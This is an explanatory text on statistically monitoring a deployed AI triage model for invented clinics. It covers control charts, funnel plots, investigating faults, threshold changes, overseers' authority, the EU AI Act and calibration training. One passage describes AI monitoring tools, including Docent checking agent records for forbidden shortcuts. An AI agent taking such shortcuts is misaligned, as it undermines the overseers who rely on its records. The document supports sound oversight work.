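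The formula assumes that messages are independent, which is false during an outbreak, and that the underlying rate is steady, which may be false in winter. Cordier and colleagues studied 151,588 bowel operations in France, where 4.2% of patients died in the third quarter of the year compared with 3.9% over the whole year, partly because summer patients were older and sicker. They compared charts adjusted only for patients' characteristics with charts also adjusted for season and long-term trend. Of the 59 signals that appeared on either kind of chart, 19 appeared on only one. The clinics would need at least a year of data to tell a winter peak from drift.

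The formula also fails for very small counts. With 20 urgent Spanish messages a week and a true miss rate of 5%, the upper limit would be 19.6%, so four misses would set off an alarm. Chance produces four or more misses in 1.6% of weeks, over ten times as often as a three-standard-deviation limit should allow. Exact binomial limits, which Cordier and colleagues used, avoid this error. But 20 messages are too few for a useful weekly chart anyway, so the Spanish miss rate belongs on a chart where each point covers ten weeks.

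Control limits are easy to confuse with the intended pattern, but they are calculated from the model's own past results, so a model that has always missed 15% of urgent Spanish messages will stay within them. The dashboard needs control limits to show whether the miss rate has changed and the physicians' 5% limit to show whether it is acceptable. Sometimes the written rule may need to change instead of the model. The updated model's flag rate is stable at 8%, which is below the 10–20% range in the clinics' written rule. If ten weeks of samples show that recall has held up, the physicians should revise that rule and record why.

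### Charts that accumulate small shifts

A p-chart uses each week's data almost in isolation, so it catches sudden jumps well but is slow to catch small, lasting changes. If the flag rate rose from 8% to 9% and stayed there, the model would flag 180 messages in an average week, below the upper limit of 196. The first point above that limit would appear after about ten weeks on average.

A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total instead. The clinics expect 160 flags a week and want to detect a rise to 180, so they set a reference value halfway between, at 170. Each week they add the number of flags above 170, or subtract the number below it, and never let the total fall below zero. They investigate if the total passes 36. Four weeks might look like this:

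| Week | Flags | Above 170 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 183 | 13 | 21 |
| 3 | 174 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 184 | 14 | 39 |

None of these weeks breaks either p-chart rule, but the running total passes 36 in the fourth week. A CUSUM with these settings would detect the rise in about four weeks on average, with roughly as many false alarms as the p-chart's upper limit produces. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* describes a comparison of four kinds of chart in which CUSUM charts were particularly quick to detect rises in adverse events. It also warns that an unadjusted CUSUM in surgery may respond to a change in the patients rather than in the surgery.

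However, a running total above 170 means little to a busy physician. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* that charts for surgeons have to balance statistical rigor with ease of use. They describe a simpler chart that plots observed minus expected events, and they say people can read it without statistical training. On that chart, the four weeks above would end at 79 flags more than expected. The clinics could show physicians this line and let software run the CUSUM in the background.

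### Comparing clinics with a funnel plot

A funnel plot compares sites over the same period. Each site is a dot, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its rate on the vertical one. The limits are wide for small sites and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. One week in the invented group might look like this, with the clinics ranked as in a league table:

| Clinic | Messages | Flagged | Rate | Limits |
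|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 14 | 14.0% | 0–16.1% |
| B | 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 3.9–12.1% |
| C | 400 | 26 | 6.5% | 3.9–12.1% |
| A | 700 | 45 | 6.4% | 4.9–11.1% |
| D | 250 | 16 | 6.4% | 2.9–13.1% |
| E | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 1.4–14.6% |

Clinic F has the highest rate, but the model would flag 14 or more messages from a clinic that small by chance in roughly 3% of weeks. Only clinic B is outside its limits, and the model may still be working well there, since B's patients may be older and sicker. The physicians could check by reading B's 50 flagged messages. If about 58% are urgent, as in the group as a whole, the patients explain the difference. If only 30% are, the model is probably flagging messages because of something specific to clinic B, such as a standard phrase in its message form.

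*Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* (Gale, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to English hospitals that treated heart attacks. The official tables sorted hospitals into three bands by how close they came to a fixed target, much like a red-amber-green rating. One target was to give 48% of eligible patients a clot-dissolving drug within an hour of their call for help. According to the table, 116 hospitals missed this target badly. The average hospital was also at 48%, and only 28 hospitals were below the funnel's lower limit. Chance was enough to explain most of the other shortfalls.

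Funnel plots can also make hospitals look worse. The target for prescribing aspirin was 80%, and only 16 hospitals missed it. But the average was well above the target, so 24 hospitals fell below the funnel's lower limit, including 8 that had met the target but were still clearly worse than their peers.

Both limits and targets have to allow for real differences between sites. On the chart for drug treatment within 30 minutes of arrival, 48 of 230 hospitals were outside the limits, compared with fewer than one expected by chance alone. When that many sites are outside, they are probably not all doing the same thing, and asking what separates the groups may be more useful than investigating the sites one by one.

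### Forty indicators and one false alarm

Suppose the clinics track five rates for each of eight slices (six clinics and two languages). That makes 40 indicators. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The average is two a week, or 104 a year. A physician who investigated each for an hour would soon stop looking and would miss the real alarm.

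The two control-chart rules, with their 0.44% risk per point, would cut this to about nine false alarms a year. Wider limits would reduce it further but delay the detection of real faults. Another approach is to pick three or four main indicators in advance, such as recall in each language, and investigate alarms on those immediately. For an alarm on any other indicator, the physicians would only check whether it recurs in the following weeks' messages.

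Real indicators are rarely independent. If nurses judge flags well, the override rate is the share of flags that are wrong, so it rises as precision falls. Correlated indicators produce fewer weeks with false alarms than independent ones would, but in those weeks several indicators tend to give false alarms at once. Three alarms can then look like three pieces of evidence when the same 20 unusual messages caused them all.

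The same arithmetic applies to anyone who searches through slices until something looks wrong. With enough combinations of language, clinic and message type, at least one will look bad by chance in any given week. The search is still worth doing, because some faults are confined to a small slice, but a suspected fault has to be confirmed on messages that weren't used to find it.

### Does the display change what people decide?

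The evidence on display comes from people judging hospitals and surgical teams, and none of the trials below involved AI.

In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) gave 221 Swedish healthcare decision-makers results for 12 to 16 hospitals on each of four measures of cancer care. They randomly assigned participants to see the results as league tables or funnel plots. For each hospital, participants could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. Those with league tables suggested action 44% of the time, and those with funnel plots 21%. Funnel plots led to more appropriate decisions on average, but people using them were more likely to miss cases that needed a response. That is a serious drawback for a clinic where a missed emergency is as bad as 50 false alarms, and a reason to pair the chart with a written rule on when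 to act.

*The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants identified outlying data more accurately with control charts than with league tables or plain line graphs. They were much less able to use what they saw to decide whether to investigate or where to go for treatment. Similarly, in Chrusch and Martin's project, 78% of the 40 intensive care leaders who answered a survey preferred the new reports, but the most common question was how to interpret them. Training seems to help hospitals adopt control charts, although *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) found that use also rose in hospitals without the training.

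Unlike those experiments, which measured decisions on paper, the SHEWHART trial measured what happened to patients. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery at 40 French hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 20 surgical departments to receive control charts every quarter and 20 to carry on as usual, then compared how outcomes changed in each group between 2014–15 and 2017–18.

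The charts tracked deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications for each type of operation. Teams hung them in the operating room and discussed them at meetings. At each hospital, a surgeon and a colleague led the work, kept a log of changes and attended three days of training.

Major adverse events rose from 10.9% to 11.1% of patients in the hospitals with charts, and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the comparison hospitals. After adjusting for patients' risks, Duclos and colleagues estimate that the program lowered the rate by 0.9 percentage points relative to usual care (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event prevented for every 114 patients. The odds of death fell by 16% relative to the comparison hospitals, though the interval ran from 1% to 29%. More than half of the overall difference came from the comparison hospitals getting worse.

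It is hard to say how much of this effect came from the charts. Each pair of leaders logged an average of 20 changes to care over the two years, but the median hospital had only three signals on its charts. Something else, such as the meetings themselves, must have prompted most of the changes. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that attention to quality, rather than the charts, might explain the improvement. The benefit was larger in hospitals that followed the program closely, but those hospitals may have been better organized to begin with. The 40 departments were also the first to respond of the 134 eligible, so they were probably keener than most.

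A large American trial, described in *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022), had a less encouraging result. It added weekly control charts to the usual infection monitoring at 29 community hospitals, starting at different times for different groups of operations. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods, and those investigations found many more infections where staff had departed from good practice. But the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that chance could explain.

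The contrast may be due to who received the information. In France, the surgeons who saw the charts could change their own practice the next morning. In the American trial, epidemiologists reviewed the signals first, and finding a lapse did not ensure that anyone corrected it. If that is right, even an excellent AI dashboard may have little effect unless someone has the authority to make the vendor respond, because the physicians in the clinics depend on the vendor to change the model.

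### Tools that group and summarize outputs

A dashboard tracks only faults that someone has already thought to count. For free text, such as a chatbot's replies or the one-line summaries that the clinics' software writes for nurses, experts also need a way to find faults nobody has identified yet. Several AI developers and research groups have built tools that use language models to sort through more text than a person could read.

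Anthropic introduced one such tool, Clio, in December 2024 to study how people use its Claude models. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, and software groups summaries with similar meanings. A language model then names the groups and arranges them into broader ones that an analyst can browse without programming. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The network was visible in the pattern across accounts, even though no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

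In 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce released Docent, a tool for examining the long records that AI agents leave as they work through a task. A user types a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent took a forbidden shortcut. A language model then checks each record, links to the passages that match, and groups the matches. A domain expert can follow the links to read the original passages and decide whether the tool was right.

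These tools are better at describing common patterns than at finding rare ones. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A tool could do that well and still miss an important message, since a single message hardly affects the mix. To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few users, which removes some rare cases.

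This could happen in the clinics with the refill request that mentions chest tightness in its last line. A language model might summarize it as "asks for a refill", and the tool would put it in a group of, say, 300 messages called "medication refills". A physician who read ten random messages from the group would have a 1 in 30 chance of seeing it. Searching the original messages for "chest" would find it, but a search for "fainting" would not find the regional word unless someone had included that word in the search.

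The physicians can measure this risk before relying on the tool. They could collect 50 old messages in which a dangerous symptom appears briefly or late, run them through the tool, and count how many summaries still mention the symptom. Even if all 50 do, the tool could still omit the symptom from up to 6% of summaries of messages like these, by the rule of three.

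## Deciding what to change when the pattern is wrong

When a rate exceeds its limit, the overseers must find the cause before choosing a remedy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, likens applying the same correction to every fault to treating a patient without a diagnosis. In the invented clinics, the overseers must explain why the model misses about 15% of urgent messages from Spanish speakers, when the physicians' limit is 5%.

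### Finding the cause

Hospitals face the same problem with death rates. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) examines an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. The ratio is the number of actual deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicted for such patients, multiplied by 100, so it can rise because more patients die or because the model predicts fewer deaths.

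Most of the rise came from one of the trust's two hospitals, where the number of deaths had barely changed but expected deaths had fallen. Patients there were about as old as before and stayed longer, so they were probably no healthier. But staff had been recording fewer secondary diagnoses, which made patients appear healthier in the statistical model. Mohammed and Stevens could not tell how much of the rise this explained, but the trust's own review of case notes found no significant concerns about care.

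They also describe a "pyramid" of investigation used in Queensland, Australia. Investigators begin with questions about the data and move up to the quality of care only if the evidence justifies it. Overseers of an AI system can similarly start with the data, then check the mix of cases, the labeling, the users' behavior and finally the model. This order helps because the early checks usually take little effort, and a fault in the data can look like a fault in the model.

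For each of the 11 missed Spanish messages in their ten-week sample, the physicians first compare what the patient sent with what the model received, since a texting service that cut off long messages could have removed a last line about chest tightness. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes a data fault at a company that uses a model to predict which customers are about to leave. The number of special offers meant to keep those customers rises by 22% in a week. Recorded activity has dropped equally in every customer group, and the team traces the drop to a software rollout that damaged the data. When the model uses data from before the rollout, the number of offers returns to normal. The clinics' problem affects one language much more than the other, which makes a general data fault less likely, and the physicians find that all 11 messages arrived intact.

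Next, the physicians check whether the mix of cases has changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) groups changes in data into three kinds. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, such as when farmworkers start sending very short texts. In *label shift*, the share of each outcome changes, such as when a bad winter doubles the number of urgent messages. In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, such as when new research leads physicians to treat a formerly routine symptom as urgent.

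It is hard to predict how often case mix will explain an alarm. Cordier and colleagues found that adjusting surgical charts for season and trend changed about a third of the signals. But *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, a study of heart bypass surgery in New York State, found that charts over time gave much the same signals with or without adjustment for patients' risks. If 5 of the clinics' 11 missed messages are very short texts, the farmworkers' arrival may explain why the miss rate rose. The rate is still unacceptable, though, because the 5% limit is there to protect whoever writes to the clinics.

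Labels can also change while the messages stay the same. If a new physician calls more Spanish messages urgent than a predecessor did, the measured miss rate will rise even if the model works as before. To check, the current physicians relabel part of the frozen reference set without seeing the old labels. AI graders need the same check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that growing disagreement between an AI judge and clinicians may come from the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases.

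Users' behavior can change too. Patients may have learned to phone about obvious emergencies, so the urgent messages they still write are the harder ones. Receptionists would probably know about such a change, and asking them is quicker than searching the data.

If none of these checks explains the misses, the physicians test the model itself. A bilingual nurse translates the 11 missed messages into English, along with others that the model caught, without knowing which are which. Suppose the model flags 8 of the 11 translations. Then it was able to detect the danger in those 8 messages in English but not in Spanish. It misses the other 3 in both languages because they are so short.

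Counting misses doesn't explain why each one happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the conferences at which surgeons review bad outcomes without assigning blame. Reviewers would record what triggered each failure, how it happened, how it affected care and what to do about it. For the message about fainting, the trigger was a regional word, the model failed to recognize it, and an emergency went to the routine queue. The remedy might be to teach the model that word and test it on other regional words. The framework has had little testing so far. Two of its authors classified five illustrative cases and agreed on every point, which is weak evidence that outsiders would agree about real cases.

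An investigation like this can take weeks, and the model misses about three urgent Spanish messages each week. Until the physicians know the cause, the clinics should have a bilingual nurse read every Spanish message the model doesn't flag.

### Seven possible responses

These responses run from mildest to strongest:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One odd week that chance could explain, with no breach of the "never" rule | More patients wait if the fault is real |
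| Add case-level review for one slice | A credible sign of harm there, even if nobody knows the cause | Reading 340 unflagged Spanish messages a week takes nearly six hours at a minute each |
| Move a threshold | Many missed messages scored just below it | More false alarms |
| Rewrite the model's instructions | The misses share a feature that someone can describe, and the new wording catches them in tests | Possible new errors elsewhere, so the physicians must rerun the whole reference set |
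| Restrict use | Staff can recognize the affected slice in advance, and milder fixes have failed | Staff sort those messages by hand, and patients may wait longer |
| Suspend | Severe harm is continuing, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | Nurses must find 100 urgent messages among 2,000 without help |
| Retrain or replace | The fault lies in the model and survives cheaper fixes, and there are enough labeled examples for training and testing | Months of work, possible new faults and new baselines for every chart |

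Rewriting instructions works only for a language model that follows them, while an older kind of classifier would need retraining. Some remedies don't require changing the model. For the very short texts, the clinics could send an automatic reply in Spanish asking whether the patient has chest pain, fainting or trouble breathing.

The overseers don't have to try these responses in order. If severe harm is continuing, they may need to suspend the model first and investigate afterward. But suspension can also do harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that turning off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and recommends verifying the fallback beforehand. If the clinics turned off their model and nurses read messages in order of arrival, the 93 urgent messages the model catches each week would lose their priority. The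 clinics should practice sorting messages by hand before a suspension makes it necessary.

### Working through a threshold change

Suppose the model flags any message that it gives at least a 10% chance of being urgent. In a typical week it flags 20 of the 360 Spanish messages, of which 17 are urgent and 3 are false alarms. It therefore wrongly flags about 1% of routine Spanish messages, compared with 4% in English. The model flags Spanish messages sparingly, so a lower threshold might help.

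The physicians can estimate the effect by applying lower thresholds to the saved scores of messages they have already labeled. For Spanish messages in an average week, they find:

| Threshold | Urgent messages missed, of 20 | False alarms | False alarms added per extra catch, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (current) | 3 | 3 | |
| 5% | 2 | 18 | 15 |
| 2% | 1 | 48 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 93 | 90 |

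The physicians decided earlier that one missed urgent message is as bad as 50 false alarms, so they should stop lowering the threshold at 2%. Compared with the current threshold, this avoids 2 misses a week and adds 45 false alarms. The miss rate for Spanish speakers falls from 15% to 5%, which is exactly the limit, and the nurses open 207 flagged messages a week instead of 160.

Comparing each row with the one above matters because it shows that the last step adds 45 false alarms to catch one more urgent message every two weeks. Comparing 10% directly with 1% would hide this, since the full change adds 90 false alarms for 2.5 extra catches, or 36 per catch, which looks acceptable.

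The change would have failed an overall accuracy target, because it adds 45 errors while preventing 2 worse ones, which lowers accuracy from about 96% to 94%.

The single threshold misses 5% of urgent messages in English and 15% in Spanish, so its results are already unequal. A separate threshold for Spanish could narrow that gap, though some people may object that it treats patients differently by language. Weighing missed urgent messages against false alarms in the same way might justify a lower threshold in English too, which the physicians should test separately.

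The estimate of misses avoided is rough because it rests on only 11 missed messages in the sample. The 2% threshold would have caught 7 of them, so the true share of misses avoided could be from about 31% to 89%. A lower threshold also won't help with messages that the model scores near zero because it doesn't recognize the word for fainting. For those, the clinics would still need new instructions or retraining.

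### Checking that the change worked

The quickest check is to count the urgent messages among those the new threshold added, which requires no comparison with earlier weeks. Nurses now open about 47 Spanish messages a week that the old threshold would have left in the routine queue. If about 2 of them are urgent, the new threshold is catching patients the old one would have missed.

The physicians need a fresh sample of unflagged messages to find out how many urgent ones the model still misses. They chose the 2% threshold because it did well on the old messages, and some of that may have been luck. They could read every unflagged Spanish message for four weeks, about 1,170 in all. Patients would send about 80 urgent Spanish messages in that time. The model would miss about 12 of them if the change had done nothing, and about 4 if it worked as predicted. If the true miss rate were still 15%,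 the model would miss 4 or fewer in only about 1 of 200 such periods, so a count of 4 would be good evidence of improvement. It would not prove that the model meets the 5% limit, because the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

Comparing the week before a change with the week after would be much less reliable, because of regression toward the mean. Even if the true miss rate stays at 15%, chance alone produces six or more misses in about 1 week in 15. A useless fix made after a six-miss week would seem to halve the misses, because the next week would still average three.

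Averages over ten weeks are less vulnerable, but they can still mislead if the physicians chose the weeks because those weeks looked bad. For a new version of the model, the best protection is to run the old and new versions on the same fresh messages and have physicians label the messages without knowing which version flagged which ones. Luck, season and outbreaks then affect both versions equally.

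The physicians should also recalculate the limits on the flag-rate chart. Its upper limit was 196 messages a week, so the planned rise to 207 would otherwise set off an alarm.

### Authority to act

The person who finds a fault may not be able to fix it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

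Gaube and colleagues warn that giving overseers responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. An overseer whose reports change nothing may stop looking carefully. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) calls individual overseers the last and weakest link in the chain.

Buying software from a vendor makes the problem worse, because knowledge and control are in different places. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite an argument that holding someone accountable makes sense only if they have both. Developers know their model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while users know their own setting but may not know how the model can fail. The clinics' physicians know what the farmworkers' texts mean, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The contract should therefore let the clinics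 change thresholds, return to an earlier version and turn the model off without the vendor's consent. (For hospitals, who may take a medical device offline can be a complicated question.)

Mui and colleagues recommend that every review end with a corrective action, an accountable owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. The clinics could agree on rules like these before anything goes wrong:

- If the whole plausible range for a language's ten-week miss rate is above 5%, the chief nurse adds case-level review for that language within one working day.
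- If the model breaks the "never" rule, the medical director decides the same day whether to restrict or suspend it. A named deputy decides if the director is away.
- The vendor must explain the fault within ten working days. If it doesn't, the medical director decides whether the clinics keep using the model.

The present range for Spanish speakers, 9% to 23%, would trigger the first rule. Without such rules, the clinics might delay, because they would bear the cost of extra nursing time immediately but might never learn which patients it protected. The rules also restrain an overseer who wants to suspend the model after every bad week.

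### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or sells it under their own name, from the *deployer*, the organization that uses it. Three of its articles are especially relevant to overseeing the systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output "in any particular situation", and stop it safely.

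Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

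Article 72 requires providers to systematically collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's lifetime. According to Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, one purpose is to allow timely corrective action.

The EU has postponed much of this. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, Articles 14 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in the administration of justice. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 72 was not postponed, but it will probably have little practical effect before those dates because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that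 define those were postponed. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

Article 72 comes closest to aggregate oversight, but it assigns the work to providers, who may never meet a farmworker or a nurse. Article 14's power to override concerns particular situations, though its duty to enable monitoring could also cover error rates. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* interprets "human-in-command" oversight as controlling only a system's aggregate operation. For example, an overseer of software that sets pay raises would check that the overall results met a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions.

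Article 26 gives deployers the strongest duty to act, but their monitoring depends on the provider's instructions. Corrêa and colleagues object that the Act doesn't define what people should oversee, leaves out explicit organizational measures, and doesn't oblige providers and deployers to cooperate. None of the three articles sets an acceptable miss rate or requires separate results for each language, so clinics in the EU could probably comply with Articles 14 and 26 without calculating recall for Spanish speakers.

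The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, which it considers potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. It also mentions audits after decisions as useful. The argument for real-time oversight is strong for a single patient, but to protect every patient this way, the clinics' nurses would have to read all 1,840 unflagged messages every week, which the model is meant to spare them. The clinics used sampling and counting to find the 340 messages that most needed a nurse.

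## Training overseers and testing whether they can do the job

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't specify what they should know or how to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that each overseer "has received adequate training". In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while someone records whether they notice its faults and intervene correctly. A checklist takes little effort but can confirm compliance without showing that the oversight works. A test takes time and expertise, and its results may not apply in another setting.

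The invented clinics need a course for their physicians and a test at the end of it.

### What to teach, and in what order

Gaube and colleagues ask three things about anyone who monitors an AI system: whether they have the right information, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Training can help with noticing and interpreting, but it can't make up for a dashboard that leaves out Spanish speakers. With the right panels in place, the clinics could teach five skills in this order:

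| Session | Skill | Exercise | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading a rate with its uncertainty | The model missed 3 of 20 urgent Spanish messages. What could its underlying miss rate be? | Anywhere from about 3% to 38% |
| 2 | Choosing slices | Find the fault hidden in a month of old messages | Pick a few slices before looking, then confirm any suspicion on another month's messages |
| 3 | Reading a control chart | The model usually flags 160 messages a week. In the last four weeks it flagged 171, 188, 165 and 201. Which weeks need investigating? | Only the last, which is above the limit of 196 |
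| 4 | Forming and testing explanations | Flags drop to 110 in one week. Why? | At least two explanations, each with a check that could rule it out |
| 5 | Knowing when to call a statistician | Sort ten questions from past meetings into those the physicians can answer and those they can't | See below |

Training covers statistical uncertainty before it covers dividing the data into slices, because the smallest slices produce the most extreme rates by chance. A physician who learned to divide the data first would find many apparent faults that were due only to chance.

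The fourth session is probably the hardest for experienced physicians, because they think of a plausible cause so easily. It helps to write down what else each explanation predicts before opening the data. If a vendor's update caused the drop to 110, the drop should have started on the day of the update and affected every clinic. If a texting service has stopped forwarding some messages, the total number of messages should have fallen too.

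By the end of training, physicians should be able to compare a count with a limit without help. They should call a statistician if some messages were more likely to be selected than others, if misses cluster, if a comparison between clinics has to account for how sick their patients are, or if a decision to suspend the model depends on a borderline result. The statistician will still need the physicians to say which errors matter and how much.

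This sequence is a proposal based on the mistakes people make with rates and charts. The evidence on whether training works comes from other courses.

### A day of control-chart training

The closest existing course is Making Data Count, which the English health service began offering to hospitals in 2017. Board members attend for about 90 minutes, while analysts, clinicians and operational staff attend for one working day. They learn when to use control charts, how to make them, and how to tell real change from chance variation. The trainers use each hospital's own data.

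Kudrna and colleagues compared 10 hospitals that took the course with 10 similar hospitals that did not. For each hospital, they counted the charts in one set of board papers from before the course and in another from at least six months after it.

| | Control charts before | Control charts after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 89 of 1,235 charts (7%) | 328 of 1,567 (21%) |
| Comparison hospitals | 9 of 1,585 (0.6%) | 23 of 1,900 (1.2%) |

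The share of control charts rose by an estimated 17 percentage points more in the trained hospitals (95% confidence interval 6 to 27). The paper's figures for each hospital imply about 21 points.

The hospitals signed up after hearing about the course through social media, email or word of mouth, and were not assigned at random, so they may already have wanted to change. Three hospitals accounted for 85 of the 89 control charts in use before the training. Results varied, and while one hospital went from no control charts to 58 of its 81 charts, two had none before or after, and in another the share fell from 10% to 9%. Almost everyone who filled in a feedback form liked the training, even at hospitals that changed little, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a course worked.

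The study also counted the control charts hospitals used, not the decisions they made with them. A hospital could put a control chart on every page and still react to every dip. In the later randomized trial by Schmidtke and colleagues, use of the charts rose in untrained hospitals too. The clinics could reasonably copy the format of one day's practice on their own data, but they would have to measure something closer to the work overseers do.

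### Predicting the error rate before seeing it

A *feedback loop* is a routine in which experts record a judgment, learn the measured result and adjust. In the clinics, it could run every ten weeks. Before seeing the results, each physician writes down a range for each slice that they are 90% confident will contain the model's measured miss rate. The physicians then see the measured rates and count how many fell inside their ranges.

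A well-calibrated physician should capture about 18 of 20 results. One who captures only 11 is overconfident, since a well-calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries. A count of 16 is no cause for concern, because chance alone would produce 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. (These figures assume that the results are independent. A bad flu season could push every slice in the same direction, so 20 ranges from a single round would be weaker evidence than 20 spread over a year.)

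Counting alone is easy to cheat, because a physician who always answers "0% to 100%" will never miss. Statisticians therefore use an *interval score*, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = width + 20 × distance from the range to the result

Lower scores are better. The multiplier of 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of missing, and it gives people the best average score for stating their honest 90% range. Suppose the measured miss rate for Spanish speakers is 15%:

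| Range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8% | 6 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 146 |
| 8–18% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0–60% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The exercise also teaches physicians about sample size. If the true miss rate is 5% and a slice has 200 urgent messages, the measured rate will fall between 2.5% and 7.5% about 93% of the time. With only 20 urgent messages, the range has to widen to between 0% and 10% to contain the measured rate about as often.

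### Does calibration practice work?

People can learn calibration quickly, but the skill doesn't always transfer to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had similar results. The training helped modestly with several related tasks but didn't help with two others.

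Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling them how events turned out had very little effect. Feedback on their calibration helped, and the improvement came all at once between the second and third sessions. The clinics should therefore show physicians how many of their ranges contained the result, since the miss rates alone may teach them little.

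Better calibration also doesn't make someone better at finding faults. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Feedback on people's performance made them less overconfident, but improving their discrimination took feedback about the task itself. Similarly, a physician could learn to give wider ranges without learning which slice is most likely to have a problem.

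Calibration training has had mixed results with professionals. When 70 intelligence analysts took a commercial calibration course, they got better at estimating ranges for unknown quantities. But they started out underconfident on questions with two possible answers, and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports that feedback did not improve calibration among 69 medical residents who each diagnosed 12 cases. Residents who received feedback were less confident than the others about the cases they got right and about as overconfident about the ones they got wrong. Physicians in the clinics could respond to feedback in the same way, by widening every range, which is another reason to score width.

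There is some evidence that general training carries over to new subjects. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general practice modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The analysis matched similar students to one another, and the small effect is a reason for caution, according to the paper.

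The strongest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a course of at most an hour. The course covered base rates, common biases, averaging independent estimates and updating on new evidence. Volunteers then forecast world events, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers scored them on the squared gap between their stated probabilities and the outcomes. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years.

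In the final year, forecasts were more accurate when forecasters said they had started from how often similar events happen. Forecasters who kept updating the same questions also tended to do better, but having competed in an earlier year made no clear difference. The forecasters were keen volunteers, about two-thirds of them with some graduate education, and the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. Every question eventually had a clear answer, whereas the clinics learn the model's miss rate only if someone reads a sample.

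The clinics should therefore not assume that practice on trivia or football will prepare physicians to oversee a model. It is safer to have physicians practice on the clinics' own slices, using the same kind of range they will use at work.

### Audit and feedback for health professionals

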